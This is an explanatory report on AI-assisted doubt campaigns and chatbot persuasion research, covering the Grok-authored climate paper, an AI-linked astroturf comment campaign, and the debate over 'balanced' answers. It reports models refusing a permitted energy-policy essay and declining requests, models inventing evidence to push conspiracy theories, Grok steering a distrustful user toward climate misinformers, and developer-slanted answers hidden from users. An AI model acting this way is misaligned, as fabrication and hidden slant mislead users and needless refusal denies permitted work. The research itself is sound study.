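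So far the tool has had little visible effect. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies to Develop a "Causal Research Assistant"*, Cox's project summary for the chemistry council, reports that a pilot with authors and reviewers at the journal Global Epidemiology ended early because few people took part. The project was due to run until June 2026. Its stated aims include use in regulatory decisions, but there is no public sign that a regulator has relied on the tool.

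The EPA has again made Cox chair of its clean air committee, until 2028, and courts give that committee's advice heavy weight when they review air-quality rules, according to Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC*. Reilly and Guillén (2026) report in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* that the new committee has none of the academic researchers who usually fill most of its seats. In *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee*, the National Association of Scholars, which says it has ties to Cox, calls him an eminent figure who will improve the agency's policy.

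It is hard to say whether this is manufactured doubt. An industry with a stake in the findings funded the tool, but Cox disclosed the money and published much of the script, and nobody has shown that he withheld results. He may well be sincere, since he said in 2019, before the council funded the tool, that he did not agree that breathing sooty air can lead to an early death, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *EPA may limit review of evidence on air pollution and health risks*. The arrangement looks most like industrial selection, in which funding can tilt the debate even when the researcher is entirely honest.

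### The paper with Grok 3 as lead author

In March 2025 a website called Science of Climate Change published *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO2-Global Warming Hypothesis*, which rejects the conclusion that people are responsible for recent warming. Its first listed author was Grok 3, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The human authors included Jonathan Cohler, David Legates and Willie Soon, an astrophysicist who had failed to disclose fossil fuel funding in earlier papers. According to the paper, Grok wrote most of the text and the others edited it. No sponsor is publicly known, and the human authors may sincerely believe the paper's claims.

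*What is peer-review?*, by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, reports that the journal accepted the paper 12 days after its submission on 6 March. The publisher is a Norwegian group that opposes mainstream climate science, and the journal's stated purpose is to publish work that contradicts the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Science Feedback could not find the journal in three databases of scientific literature. The paper's claims still need a separate response, because a sound paper can be reviewed quickly, appear in an obscure journal or contain AI-written text.

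One of its main claims is that human emissions are too small to matter because they make up only about 4% of the carbon dioxide that enters the air each year. The percentage is roughly right, but the conclusion does not follow. Of every 100 units that enter the air, about 96 come from nature and 4 from people. Oceans, plants and soils take up about 98, and the remaining 2 stay in the air and add to those of earlier years. Without the human emissions, nature would be taking up at least as much as it released. This yearly surplus has raised the concentration of carbon dioxide by about half since before the industrial era.

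The paper also argues that carbon dioxide stays in the air for only a few years. An individual molecule often does, but usually because it swaps places with another molecule from the ocean or a plant, which leaves the total amount in the air unchanged.

The paper also claims that the sun explains the warming better than greenhouse gases do. Satellites have measured the sun's output since the late 1970s and found no upward trend, while the Earth has warmed considerably. Over the same period the stratosphere, a high layer of the atmosphere, has cooled, as it would with extra greenhouse gas. A brighter sun should have warmed it. The paper says climate models have failed against observations, but ExxonMobil's own projections from 1977 to 2003 were mostly accurate.

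None of these arguments was new, but promoters emphasized the novelty of an AI lead author. The website Slay News called the article the first peer-reviewed climate paper led by artificial intelligence and said it had "confirmed" that climate change is a hoax. Robert Malone, a prominent source of vaccine misinformation, shared the paper in a blog post that drew more than a million views. That is a large audience for a paper in an obscure journal, although the view count does not show how many readers believed it.

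People chose the question, gave Grok its instructions, edited the draft and decided to publish the paper. The same model could have written a paper for the other side, and this one doesn't show how it answers ordinary climate questions. Readers may still assume that Grok simply followed the evidence, because a program has no career to protect and takes no money from oil companies. That apparent neutrality may have been an advantage for a group whose human members have a record of conflicts of interest. Science Feedback quotes the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many journals follow, as saying that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work or state whether they have a conflict of interest.

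A weak paper can also reach readers through a search engine, without anyone promoting it. In *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024) searched for stock phrases that ChatGPT tends to produce and found 139 papers whose authors had apparently used it without saying so. More than half were about health, the environment or computing, and Google Scholar listed them alongside ordinary research. The method misses papers from which the phrases were deleted, so the real number was probably much higher. As with the formulaic papers based on the US health survey, there is no sign that a company was behind them, but a campaign could share them selectively.

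### The campaign against gas-appliance rules in Southern California

The California case concerns apparent public opposition more than scientific doubt. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have charged manufacturers a fee on each gas appliance and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The agency expected them to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten.

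Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the comments. He had hired CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a public opponent of the rules. He did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign or how much it cost, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

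It isn't clear what AI did in this campaign. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied using AI for it but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club campaigner, doubts the denial. Clevinger credits the company's contacts instead. He told a trade magazine that staff had approached over half a million people from its database, so roughly one in 25 would have had to send a message.

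Several messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders to check. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about the ones sent in their names.

Three of the five people who answered the agency said they knew nothing of the letters sent in their names, but five is too small a sample to support an estimate for all the senders. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share who knew nothing of their letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample, since someone surprised to hear of a letter in their name may be more likely to answer, or may mistake the agency's message for spam. The agency drew no firm conclusion. Environmental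 groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, but neither had opened a formal investigation by spring 2026.

The effect on the vote is also unproven. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", though a consultant has an obvious reason to say so in an advertisement. The board was under other pressure too. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any penalty on gas appliances in court. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many of them objected to the cost. Some of the opposition was therefore real, whoever wrote the emails. The margin was two votes, so the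 emails could have affected the outcome by changing one member's vote, which would have produced a tie. However, no board member is known to have changed sides because of them.

Similar complaints have come from North Carolina, where two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, sent through CiviClick, and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the comments against air-quality rules that carried their names. The comments came from a campaign by Speak4, another firm that advertises its use of AI. It is unclear whether AI wrote the messages in either case. Companies staged fake grassroots campaigns long before language models existed, and AI is not needed to use someone's name without permission.

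### Which inputs AI replaced

The older campaigns had to buy five kinds of input. The table shows where each came from in the three cases.

| Input | Cox's tool | Grok 3 paper | Southern California campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | Other people's, which the tool criticises | Existing studies and data | Not needed |
| Credentialed names | Cox | Soon, Legates and other human authors | Not needed |
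| Writing | AI drafts the reviews | AI wrote most of the text | Unknown; CiviClick denies using AI |
| Distribution | A journal and a website | A sympathetic journal, blogs and social media | A database of over half a million contacts |
| Apparent independence | A fixed script that treats every paper alike | An AI as lead author | Thousands of separate senders |

AI can now draft the expert criticism that companies used to buy by the hour. Syngenta paid an economist $500 an hour for work on atrazine. At that rate, ten hours on each of 50 inconvenient studies would cost $250,000. A tool like Cox's could draft all 50 reviews for a small fraction of that, although an expert would still have to correct the mistakes.

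AI also provided some of the appearance of independence, which was the hardest thing to buy. Cox's script and Grok's name both make it look as if nobody's opinion decided the result. That appearance may not last, because readers who know that a person wrote the script or chose the instructions have reason to ask who that person was and who paid, just as they would with a human author.

These efforts still depended on names and distribution that AI did not supply. Cox had chaired an EPA committee before he built the tool, and the Grok paper reached a large audience because people with followers shared it. In California, the list of contacts was probably the expensive part. If AI did write those emails, it made them look more like separate letters than copies of a form, but the agency's staff still noticed.

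No comparably documented case seems to have emerged yet from the tobacco or pesticide industry. This is only weak evidence that those companies are not using AI this way. Outsiders learned about Monsanto's ghostwriting 17 years after the glyphosate review appeared, and only because a court released the emails. Cox's tool and the Grok paper came to light more easily because their makers announced them.

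## How far AI arguments and false balance move people

Making arguments easier to produce helps a doubt campaign only if those arguments change what people believe. In older experiments relevant to this question, people read reports that gave both sides of an issue. In newer ones, they chat with a language model that argues for one side.

### What false balance does to readers

False balance was common in climate reporting for years, both on the television news that Shapiro discusses and in print. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff criticised leading American newspapers for it in 2004.

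In an account from the University of Waterloo, Koehler concludes that reporting how many experts take each side is not enough to undo false balance. In one experiment in Koehler (2016), *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, 393 people saw exactly how a panel of economists had divided on four questions. The economists largely agreed about carbon taxes and surge pricing for taxis, but split fairly evenly over how information technology and the minimum wage affect jobs. About half of the participants also read brief comments from economists on both sides. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, those people were about a third less likely to believe there was a consensus, although everyone had seen the same numbers.

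Imundo and Rapp (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion from three experiments on climate change. Contrarian views lowered readers' estimates of expert agreement, even when presented alongside the consensus view. But estimates didn't drop among readers who then saw a weight-of-evidence statement, and some of their estimates and beliefs rose. Rapp told Northwestern University (2022) that people use information about the consensus when reminded of it.

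The two results may not conflict. Koehler gave readers a count and left them to weigh the comments against it, but Imundo and Rapp put an explicit statement after the arguments. Many people have also heard that climate scientists agree, while few know what economists think of surge pricing.

Imundo and Rapp also found that the contrarian's expertise made no difference. A campaign might therefore make experts look divided without hiring an eminent scientist, though it may still need one to get newspaper coverage.

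Warning people beforehand can also help. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* tested this with a real campaign claim, taken from a website, that more than 31,000 signatures on a petition show there is no consensus on global warming. The researchers divided 392 Americans into four groups. One read the claim, one read an explanation of the misleading technique behind it, one read both, and one read neither. Reading the explanation first reduced the claim's influence.

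A chatbot that gives one paragraph to each side of a settled question probably affects its users similarly. This is an inference, because these participants read fixed texts and could not ask questions.

### Arguing people out of a conspiracy theory, and into one

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a short conversation with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories that they themselves had named. Many psychologists had expected evidence to have little effect on such beliefs. The reductions were large, at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in the two experiments, and were still present two months later.

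The same researchers later looked for the cause in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which reports an experiment with 903 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. A conversation about the theory lowered average belief from 80.5 to 65.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation about something else, such as cats and dogs, lowered it by only 1.4 points. Of the people who began above the midpoint and discussed their theory, 23% ended below it. Most of the others still leaned towards believing the theory, though on average with less confidence.

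In an earlier experiment with 1,290 people, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points, but a version in which the model was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8 points. Halving the length of the replies made no detectable difference, and neither did telling the model to inform people instead of persuading them. These comparisons could reliably detect only differences larger than about half the standard effect.

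A single message tailored to the participant's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) that conversations on political issues were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so the message had roughly two thirds of the effect. Single messages are useful to a campaign because emailing someone is easier than getting them to chat.

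Models can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans in four experiments to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They then told a model to argue for or against it, in most cases with permission to invent evidence. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference between the sizes of the two effects could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

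One participant put the chance that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour at 49%. The participant raised this to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then lowered it to 10% after a second conversation in which the model corrected the false claims. This was an extreme case. In the first experiment, only 7% of those who heard the case for a theory moved 40 points or more towards it, while 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved at least that far away from it.

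A doubt campaign can succeed with smaller shifts in belief, but it has to begin with people who accept a finding, and the participants in these experiments were unsure from the start. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that future research test whether a model can sow doubt among people who reject a conspiracy theory. Their experiments show that a model can make a weak claim more believable, which is similar to weakening belief in a strong claim but not the same.

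### Whether the truth has an advantage

AI changed people's beliefs by nearly the same amount when it argued for conspiracy theories as when it argued against them, even though fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. This is evidence against the view that AI persuasion will favour the truth because true conclusions have better evidence behind them.

AI arguments seem to persuade people through the amount of information they contain. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. On average, a conversation moved opinion 9.4 points further than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most effective of eight strategies was to give plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with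 about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the person, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

The more persuasive conversations also tended to be less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors may be a side effect of producing so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it did not become more persuasive.

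Listeners are poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Models also beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length, the models had no advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching. The models' speed can help a health agency produce accurate claims as much as it can help a company produce misleading ones.

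Accuracy alone is not a complete defence either. In their third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against conspiracy theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for them raised it by only 4.6. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to argue for a theory, it didn't try to, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did argue for one, it relied on true facts that were suggestive or out of context. In the first two experiments, belief rose by about 11 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

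This is much like selective sharing, and a model that refuses to state falsehoods could still help a company do it. To prevent that, the model would have to check whether its argument as a whole represents the evidence fairly.

Some results do favour the truth. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against a theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After a model argued for one, the proportion rose by at most 9 points. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, which would slow the spread of a campaign's claims. That caution would not help much if the campaign only wanted people to lose interest in regulation.

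Correction also worked well. In the first experiment, after a model rebutted the false claims, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory believed it 5.8 points less than they had at the start. But the researchers had told them that the model arguing for the theory might have used false information, and the correction came immediately afterwards. Someone who reads a misleading article about a pesticide may never see a correction or learn who paid for the article.

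The strongest protection came from GPT-5.2, which usually argued against conspiracy theories when researchers instructed it to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. Given the same instructions, three other leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, raised belief by 16 to 23 points. So if AI ends up favouring the truth, it will probably be because developers train their models to do so, but a campaign can choose a model without that training.

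### Climate change, vaccines and trust in the messenger

The results are weaker for settled science than for conspiracy theories. When Australian researchers had climate sceptics talk to ChatGPT, the effects were small and inconsistent and tended to fade, according to Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* A model may therefore change sceptics' minds only slightly, even when most of climate science supports its position.

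Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, asked American adults to check climate claims with ChatGPT. People who already accepted the scientific consensus tended to find what they read more credible, as did younger people and those familiar with ChatGPT. If this pattern holds generally, the people who most need correcting are the least likely to believe the correction. But these correlations cannot show that accepting the consensus causes people to trust ChatGPT, since something else, such as general trust in institutions, could explain both. They also cannot show that checking the claims changed anyone's mind, which would require a comparison with similar people who had not used ChatGPT.

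The evidence on vaccines has a similar weakness. *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* compared the beliefs of 149 American students before and after they used ChatGPT to evaluate information about flu vaccination and climate change. The study had no control group, so it is hard to tell how much ChatGPT affected their beliefs. Students might have changed their answers because they were asked the same questions twice, or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

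Two studies of chatbot conversations do not support the idea that people defer to a model because they think it is neutral. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations worked about equally well whether the researchers described the model as an AI or as a human expert. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* concludes that chatbots succeed on health topics despite people's knowledge that they are talking to an AI.

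*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that when ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists, it persuaded people less if they saw it as politically biased. A company could exploit this by attacking a chatbot as biased, without offering any evidence about its own product. Frederick Seitz's attack on the climate scientist Ben Santer worked in a similar way.

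Companies also have a reason to hide what their own chatbots are for. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people were harder to persuade on British policy issues when they knew the chatbot intended to persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, a similar warning made no detectable difference, but that experiment could have missed a moderate effect. People may also be more guarded about political opinions than about matters of fact.

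Successfully correcting one false claim may not protect people from the next. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with a model reduced belief in misinformation but did not make people better at recognising it on their own. This limitation favours campaigns that can keep producing new claims.

### From a paid survey to daily life

Most of these effects shrink considerably within months. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after one month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on a study of American voters, reports that about a third remained after the same interval. The initial effect in that study was also smaller. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that voters who chatted for about six minutes with a chatbot supporting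 the other presidential candidate moved about four points towards that candidate. People probably hold a choice of president more firmly than an opinion about a policy they have rarely considered.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline on immigration policy. In its first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later.

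| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Just the Facts*, second experiment | 903 believers in a conspiracy theory | Chat about an unrelated topic | Belief fell 13 points further | Not measured |
| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, first experiment | 1,092 people unsure of a conspiracy theory | For against against; no neutral chat | Up 13.6 or down 12.1 points | Not measured |
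| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | 76,977 British adults | No persuasive chat | 9.4 points on average | 36% to 42% left after a month (GPT-4o) |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, political issues | 2,782 people who returned | Chat about a neutral topic | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | 5,198 Americans | Unrelated video | About 13 points | About 5 points after five weeks |

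A shift of 1.9 points after several months is small, but it came from a single conversation that lasted a median of 14 minutes. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would produce a larger shift. A company trying to delay a rule may not need a lasting effect if the public consultation closes in six weeks.

A bigger problem for a campaign is getting people to listen at all. Researchers paid people to take part in these experiments, and in many of them participants explained what they believed and why before the model began to argue. A campaign would have to find such people, learn their views and hold their attention. Participants in the research by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did seem interested. They stayed for seven exchanges on average, although they could leave after two without losing their fee, but they had signed up for a survey.

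Chen and colleagues tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Even when they offered a dollar for a conversation, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the advertisement (73 of 8,253) wrote at least two messages. Across various recruitment methods, they estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements.

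That comparison depends heavily on Chen and colleagues' assumption that a video keeps only 1% of its survey effect in real life, whereas a chatbot keeps all of its effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from a panel of 12 experts, whose median was 14%. If both methods kept 14%, a persuaded voter would cost about $7 by video and $340 to $530 by chatbot. Using the same figure for both may underrate chatbots, since someone who chooses to start a conversation is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for an advertisement to end. Still, a survey result alone is a poor guide to value for money outside the survey.

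AI may make it somewhat easier to get people's attention. Bago, Bonnefon and Muller (2025), in *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, had a model rewrite the headlines of climate articles so that sceptics would expect to disagree less with the articles. In a simulated social media feed with 2,000 participants, the new headlines got more bookmarks and upvotes, especially from the most sceptical people. A campaign could use the same method to get people who trust climate science to open an article that questions it.

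*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which people signed real petitions after talking to a model. A company could use such conversations to collect genuine objections to a rule. That would avoid the problem in Southern California, where people said they had never sent the comments submitted in their names. However, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that a model's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, so changing someone's opinion does not reliably get them to act.

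Hundreds of millions of people talk to popular chatbots every week, often to learn something. A pesticide maker would have to pay for each conversation about its product, but the companies that run these chatbots already host such conversations and decide how their models argue.

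## How a model should answer a request for a balanced account: four views

Companies that run chatbots have to decide how a model should respond when someone asks for a balanced account of a settled question. Some people who ask want equal space for both sides and others want a fair account of the evidence, but no answer can provide both.

Many science communicators and campaigners want the model to state the weight of evidence whatever the user asks for. The large developers mostly want it to serve the user, which means stating facts plainly but arguing one side on request. Some critics of mainstream climate science want it to judge the arguments without deferring to a consensus. A fourth group wants it to decline to write material that denies settled findings.

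### State the weight of evidence

Science communicators have long advised against giving a myth as much prominence as the facts. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, by Stephan Lewandowsky, John Cook and colleagues, recommends stating the fact first, warning that a myth is coming, explaining how the myth misleads and then repeating the fact. A model following this advice would still describe dissent, but in proportion to its support. The experiments by Imundo and Rapp support the advice, since a plain statement of the evidence protected readers who had just seen a contrarian argument.

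In *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), the campaign group Global Witness held three chatbots to a similar standard during the COP30 climate conference. Its investigators posed as two users, one who trusted scientists and the mainstream media, and another who disliked scientists, thought Covid-19 was not real and preferred online influencers. Neither user mentioned climate before asking each chatbot the same seven questions.

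Meta AI gave both users much the same information. ChatGPT suggested some climate sceptics to the distrustful user, but warned that other scientists dispute many of their claims. Grok told the same user that the climate "crisis" was uncertain and recommended "truth-tellers", some of whom were on a fact-checking organisation's list of climate misinformers. In a press release on Common Dreams, *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies, denial and disinformation* (2025), the Global Witness campaigner Henry Peck said popular chatbots were "poisoning public understanding of settled climate science". Global Witness thinks that people with unconventional beliefs deserve the same reliable information as everyone else.

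Testing two invented users and seven questions is enough to show that a chatbot can behave this way, but not how often. Global Witness also criticised some answers that had little to do with settled science, such as Grok's suggestion of a post calling for more money for carbon capture. It objected because experts have linked the promotion of such solutions to disinformation campaigns. Whether governments should fund carbon capture is a question of policy, and informed people disagree about it.

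The best objection to the weight-of-evidence view is that somebody has to decide what counts as settled, and people who care about a problem are tempted to call their preferred solution settled when only the cause is. A chatbot that made the same mistake would be taking political sides in millions of conversations while claiming to report science.

Defenders can reply that any division of space between the sides reflects a judgement about the evidence, and that an equal split is a bad judgement on a settled question. They can also keep the settled claim narrow. A model can state plainly that human emissions are warming the planet and still treat carbon capture, nuclear power and carbon taxes as open to debate. This reply works if developers keep the claim narrow, which Global Witness did not always do.

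### Serve the user

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version treats informing people and arguing on their behalf as separate tasks (OpenAI, 2025). Its instructions for informing people come close to defining a weight-of-evidence answer. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support". Where there are several perspectives, it should give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. It should also avoid "false neutrality" when no valid opposing perspective exists.

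Under the same part of the document, the model should generally write from any point on a spectrum of opinion if a user asks. The examples include an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys and a case that Stalin was a good leader. In the approved answer about Stalin, the model first notes that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths and then makes the case. OpenAI evidently thinks the model can add a short note like this and still do what the user asked. None of the examples involves arguing against a settled scientific finding, so readers must infer how the rule would apply to one.

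OpenAI has revised the document several times since then. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A request for "both sides" of the smoking question arguably contains such a premise. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He mainly complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

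Objectivity remains a strong default in the new version of OpenAI's model behavior guidelines, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not guess that they want one. By that rule, a chatbot should not slant its climate answers because a user distrusts vaccines. On ordinary questions, OpenAI's policy is largely consistent with Global Witness's demand.

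They differ over requests for argument. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends following users' instructions even when some people would dislike the result. If the company trained models to follow only instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A student who asks for a debate essay usually knows better than OpenAI why they need it.

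Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies less on rules and more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to give balanced information on questions that divide informed people and to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold. But where the evidence is clear, as it is on the shape of the Earth, Claude should generally say so, even if the answer is unwelcome. Anthropic does not count a persuasive essay written at a user's request as a lie, because Claude and the user both know that it isn't a sincere statement of Claude's beliefs.

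Other people may read the essay, and a user can easily delete the label before publishing it. Keeping to true facts doesn't fully solve this problem, because Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that a model restricted to accurate arguments could still slightly raise belief in conspiracy theories.

A company that builds a product on the model can also choose its slant before anyone uses it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model then answers a user's question about its beliefs with a plain "No". OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It forbids some kinds of intentional deception, and it does not let outside developers bias ChatGPT itself in ways that would stop users from forming informed opinions. The ChatGPT rule does not cover a pesticide maker's own help page, however.

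People who favour serving the user reply that anyone who removes a label is responsible for what happens next. They can add that one-sided essays were easy to get long before AI, and that a refusal would inconvenience a student far more than a company with its own writers. This is convincing for a single essay, but much less so for a hidden system prompt, because the people reading the answers did not ask for a slant and see no label. OpenAI and other developers could address much of this problem by requiring companies to tell users when they have instructed a model to take a side.

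### Judge the arguments instead of the consensus

Joe Nalven, writing on the climatologist Judith Curry's website Climate Etc., complains that chatbots present one view of climate change as neutral fact. Nalven argues that they repeat that 99% of scientists agree because the phrase is common in their training text, not because they have checked it. Nalven calls the alternative "climate realism", the view that carbon dioxide has risen and people contribute to warming, but with more emphasis on uncertainty and on the costs of climate policy.

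Nalven tested the idea on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. At first, all three strongly supported the statement that human activity is the main driver of climate change. Nalven then gave each four documents that challenge the mainstream account, and all three adopted the language of climate realism. The change lasted only until the conversation ended.

Users cannot make such a change permanent, so Nalven wants the US government to require it of the AI companies it buys from. Models would have to label how confident scientists are in each claim, separate observations from projections, and present caution about risk as one policy approach among several. Their training data would have to include dissenting scientists in proportion to their share of the peer-reviewed literature. *From Consensus to Complexity* (Climate Etc., 2025), an appendix that Claude wrote from Nalven's documents,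 adds that models should present competing ways of thinking about risk without calling any of them mainstream.

Elon Musk's company xAI has similar aims for Grok, which it describes as "maximally truth-seeking". In instructions published in May 2025, xAI told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or the media. Grok's answers to Global Witness's distrustful user do not look like careful scepticism, although nobody outside xAI can say whether the instructions influenced them.

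Part of Nalven's complaint is fair. Tamang (2025), in *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, describes a study that compared models' answers with statements from the 2023 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The models often overestimated the effects of climate change, especially when the researchers asked them to answer as a climate scientist. But the researchers could detect this exaggeration only by measuring the answers against the experts' consensus. The IPCC already attaches confidence levels to its findings, so a good weight-of-evidence answer would include much of the labelling that Nalven wants.

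As Nalven admits, the experiment is weak evidence that climate realism is right. A model that changes its mind after reading four documents might do the same if all four argued for a false claim. Two of the documents were Nalven's own, and another was a 2025 report for the US Department of Energy, co-written by Curry. A fact-check by Carbon Brief, a website that covers climate science, includes the objection that the report's figures for the direct benefits of carbon dioxide are more than twice those in the best research, and that the report never sets those benefits against the damage from climate change. The models were unlikely to find this objection unless someone told them to look for it.

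Nalven's rule about training data also works against the proposal. Very few peer-reviewed papers reject human-caused warming, so a proportional training sample would contain very little dissent on that point. It would contain more dissent on questions such as how much damage a given amount of warming will do, but a weight-of-evidence answer would also give dissent more space on those questions.

Models are still uneven judges of evidence. In Yang's experiment, most of the agents reached different verdicts on identical numbers depending on whether the supposed cause of cancer was alcohol or a vaccine. Until models stop doing this, the conclusions experts have reached over decades are a useful check on a model's quick judgment. The best reply is that a consensus only summarizes the evidence, so a model able to assess the evidence directly should not need it. This reply may become more persuasive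 as models improve.

### Decline to write material that denies settled findings

Two groups that monitor misinformation have tested chatbots in a way that implies a stricter standard. In both tests, a chatbot asked to write a false claim passed only if it refused or rebutted the claim. In January 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ChatGPT had written false narratives in response to 80 of 100 requests. That April the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported a similar result for Google's chatbot Bard, 78 out of 100, on topics that included climate change and vaccines.

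The case for refusing is that a model creates new material, whereas a library or search engine only helps people find what already exists. Nobody has a pressing need for another article denying that smoking causes cancer, and a campaign can use every extra one. Google set a precedent in advertising in 2021, when it stopped letting publishers earn money from its adverts on pages that contradict the scientific consensus on the existence and causes of climate change. At least one model, GPT-5.2, came close to refusing when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told it to promote conspiracy theories.

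Refusals are hard to limit to requests that dispute settled science. In December 2022 Alex Epstein, who writes in defence of fossil fuels, asked ChatGPT to argue that people should use more of them. It refused, although the request was about energy policy and did not require denying any scientific finding.

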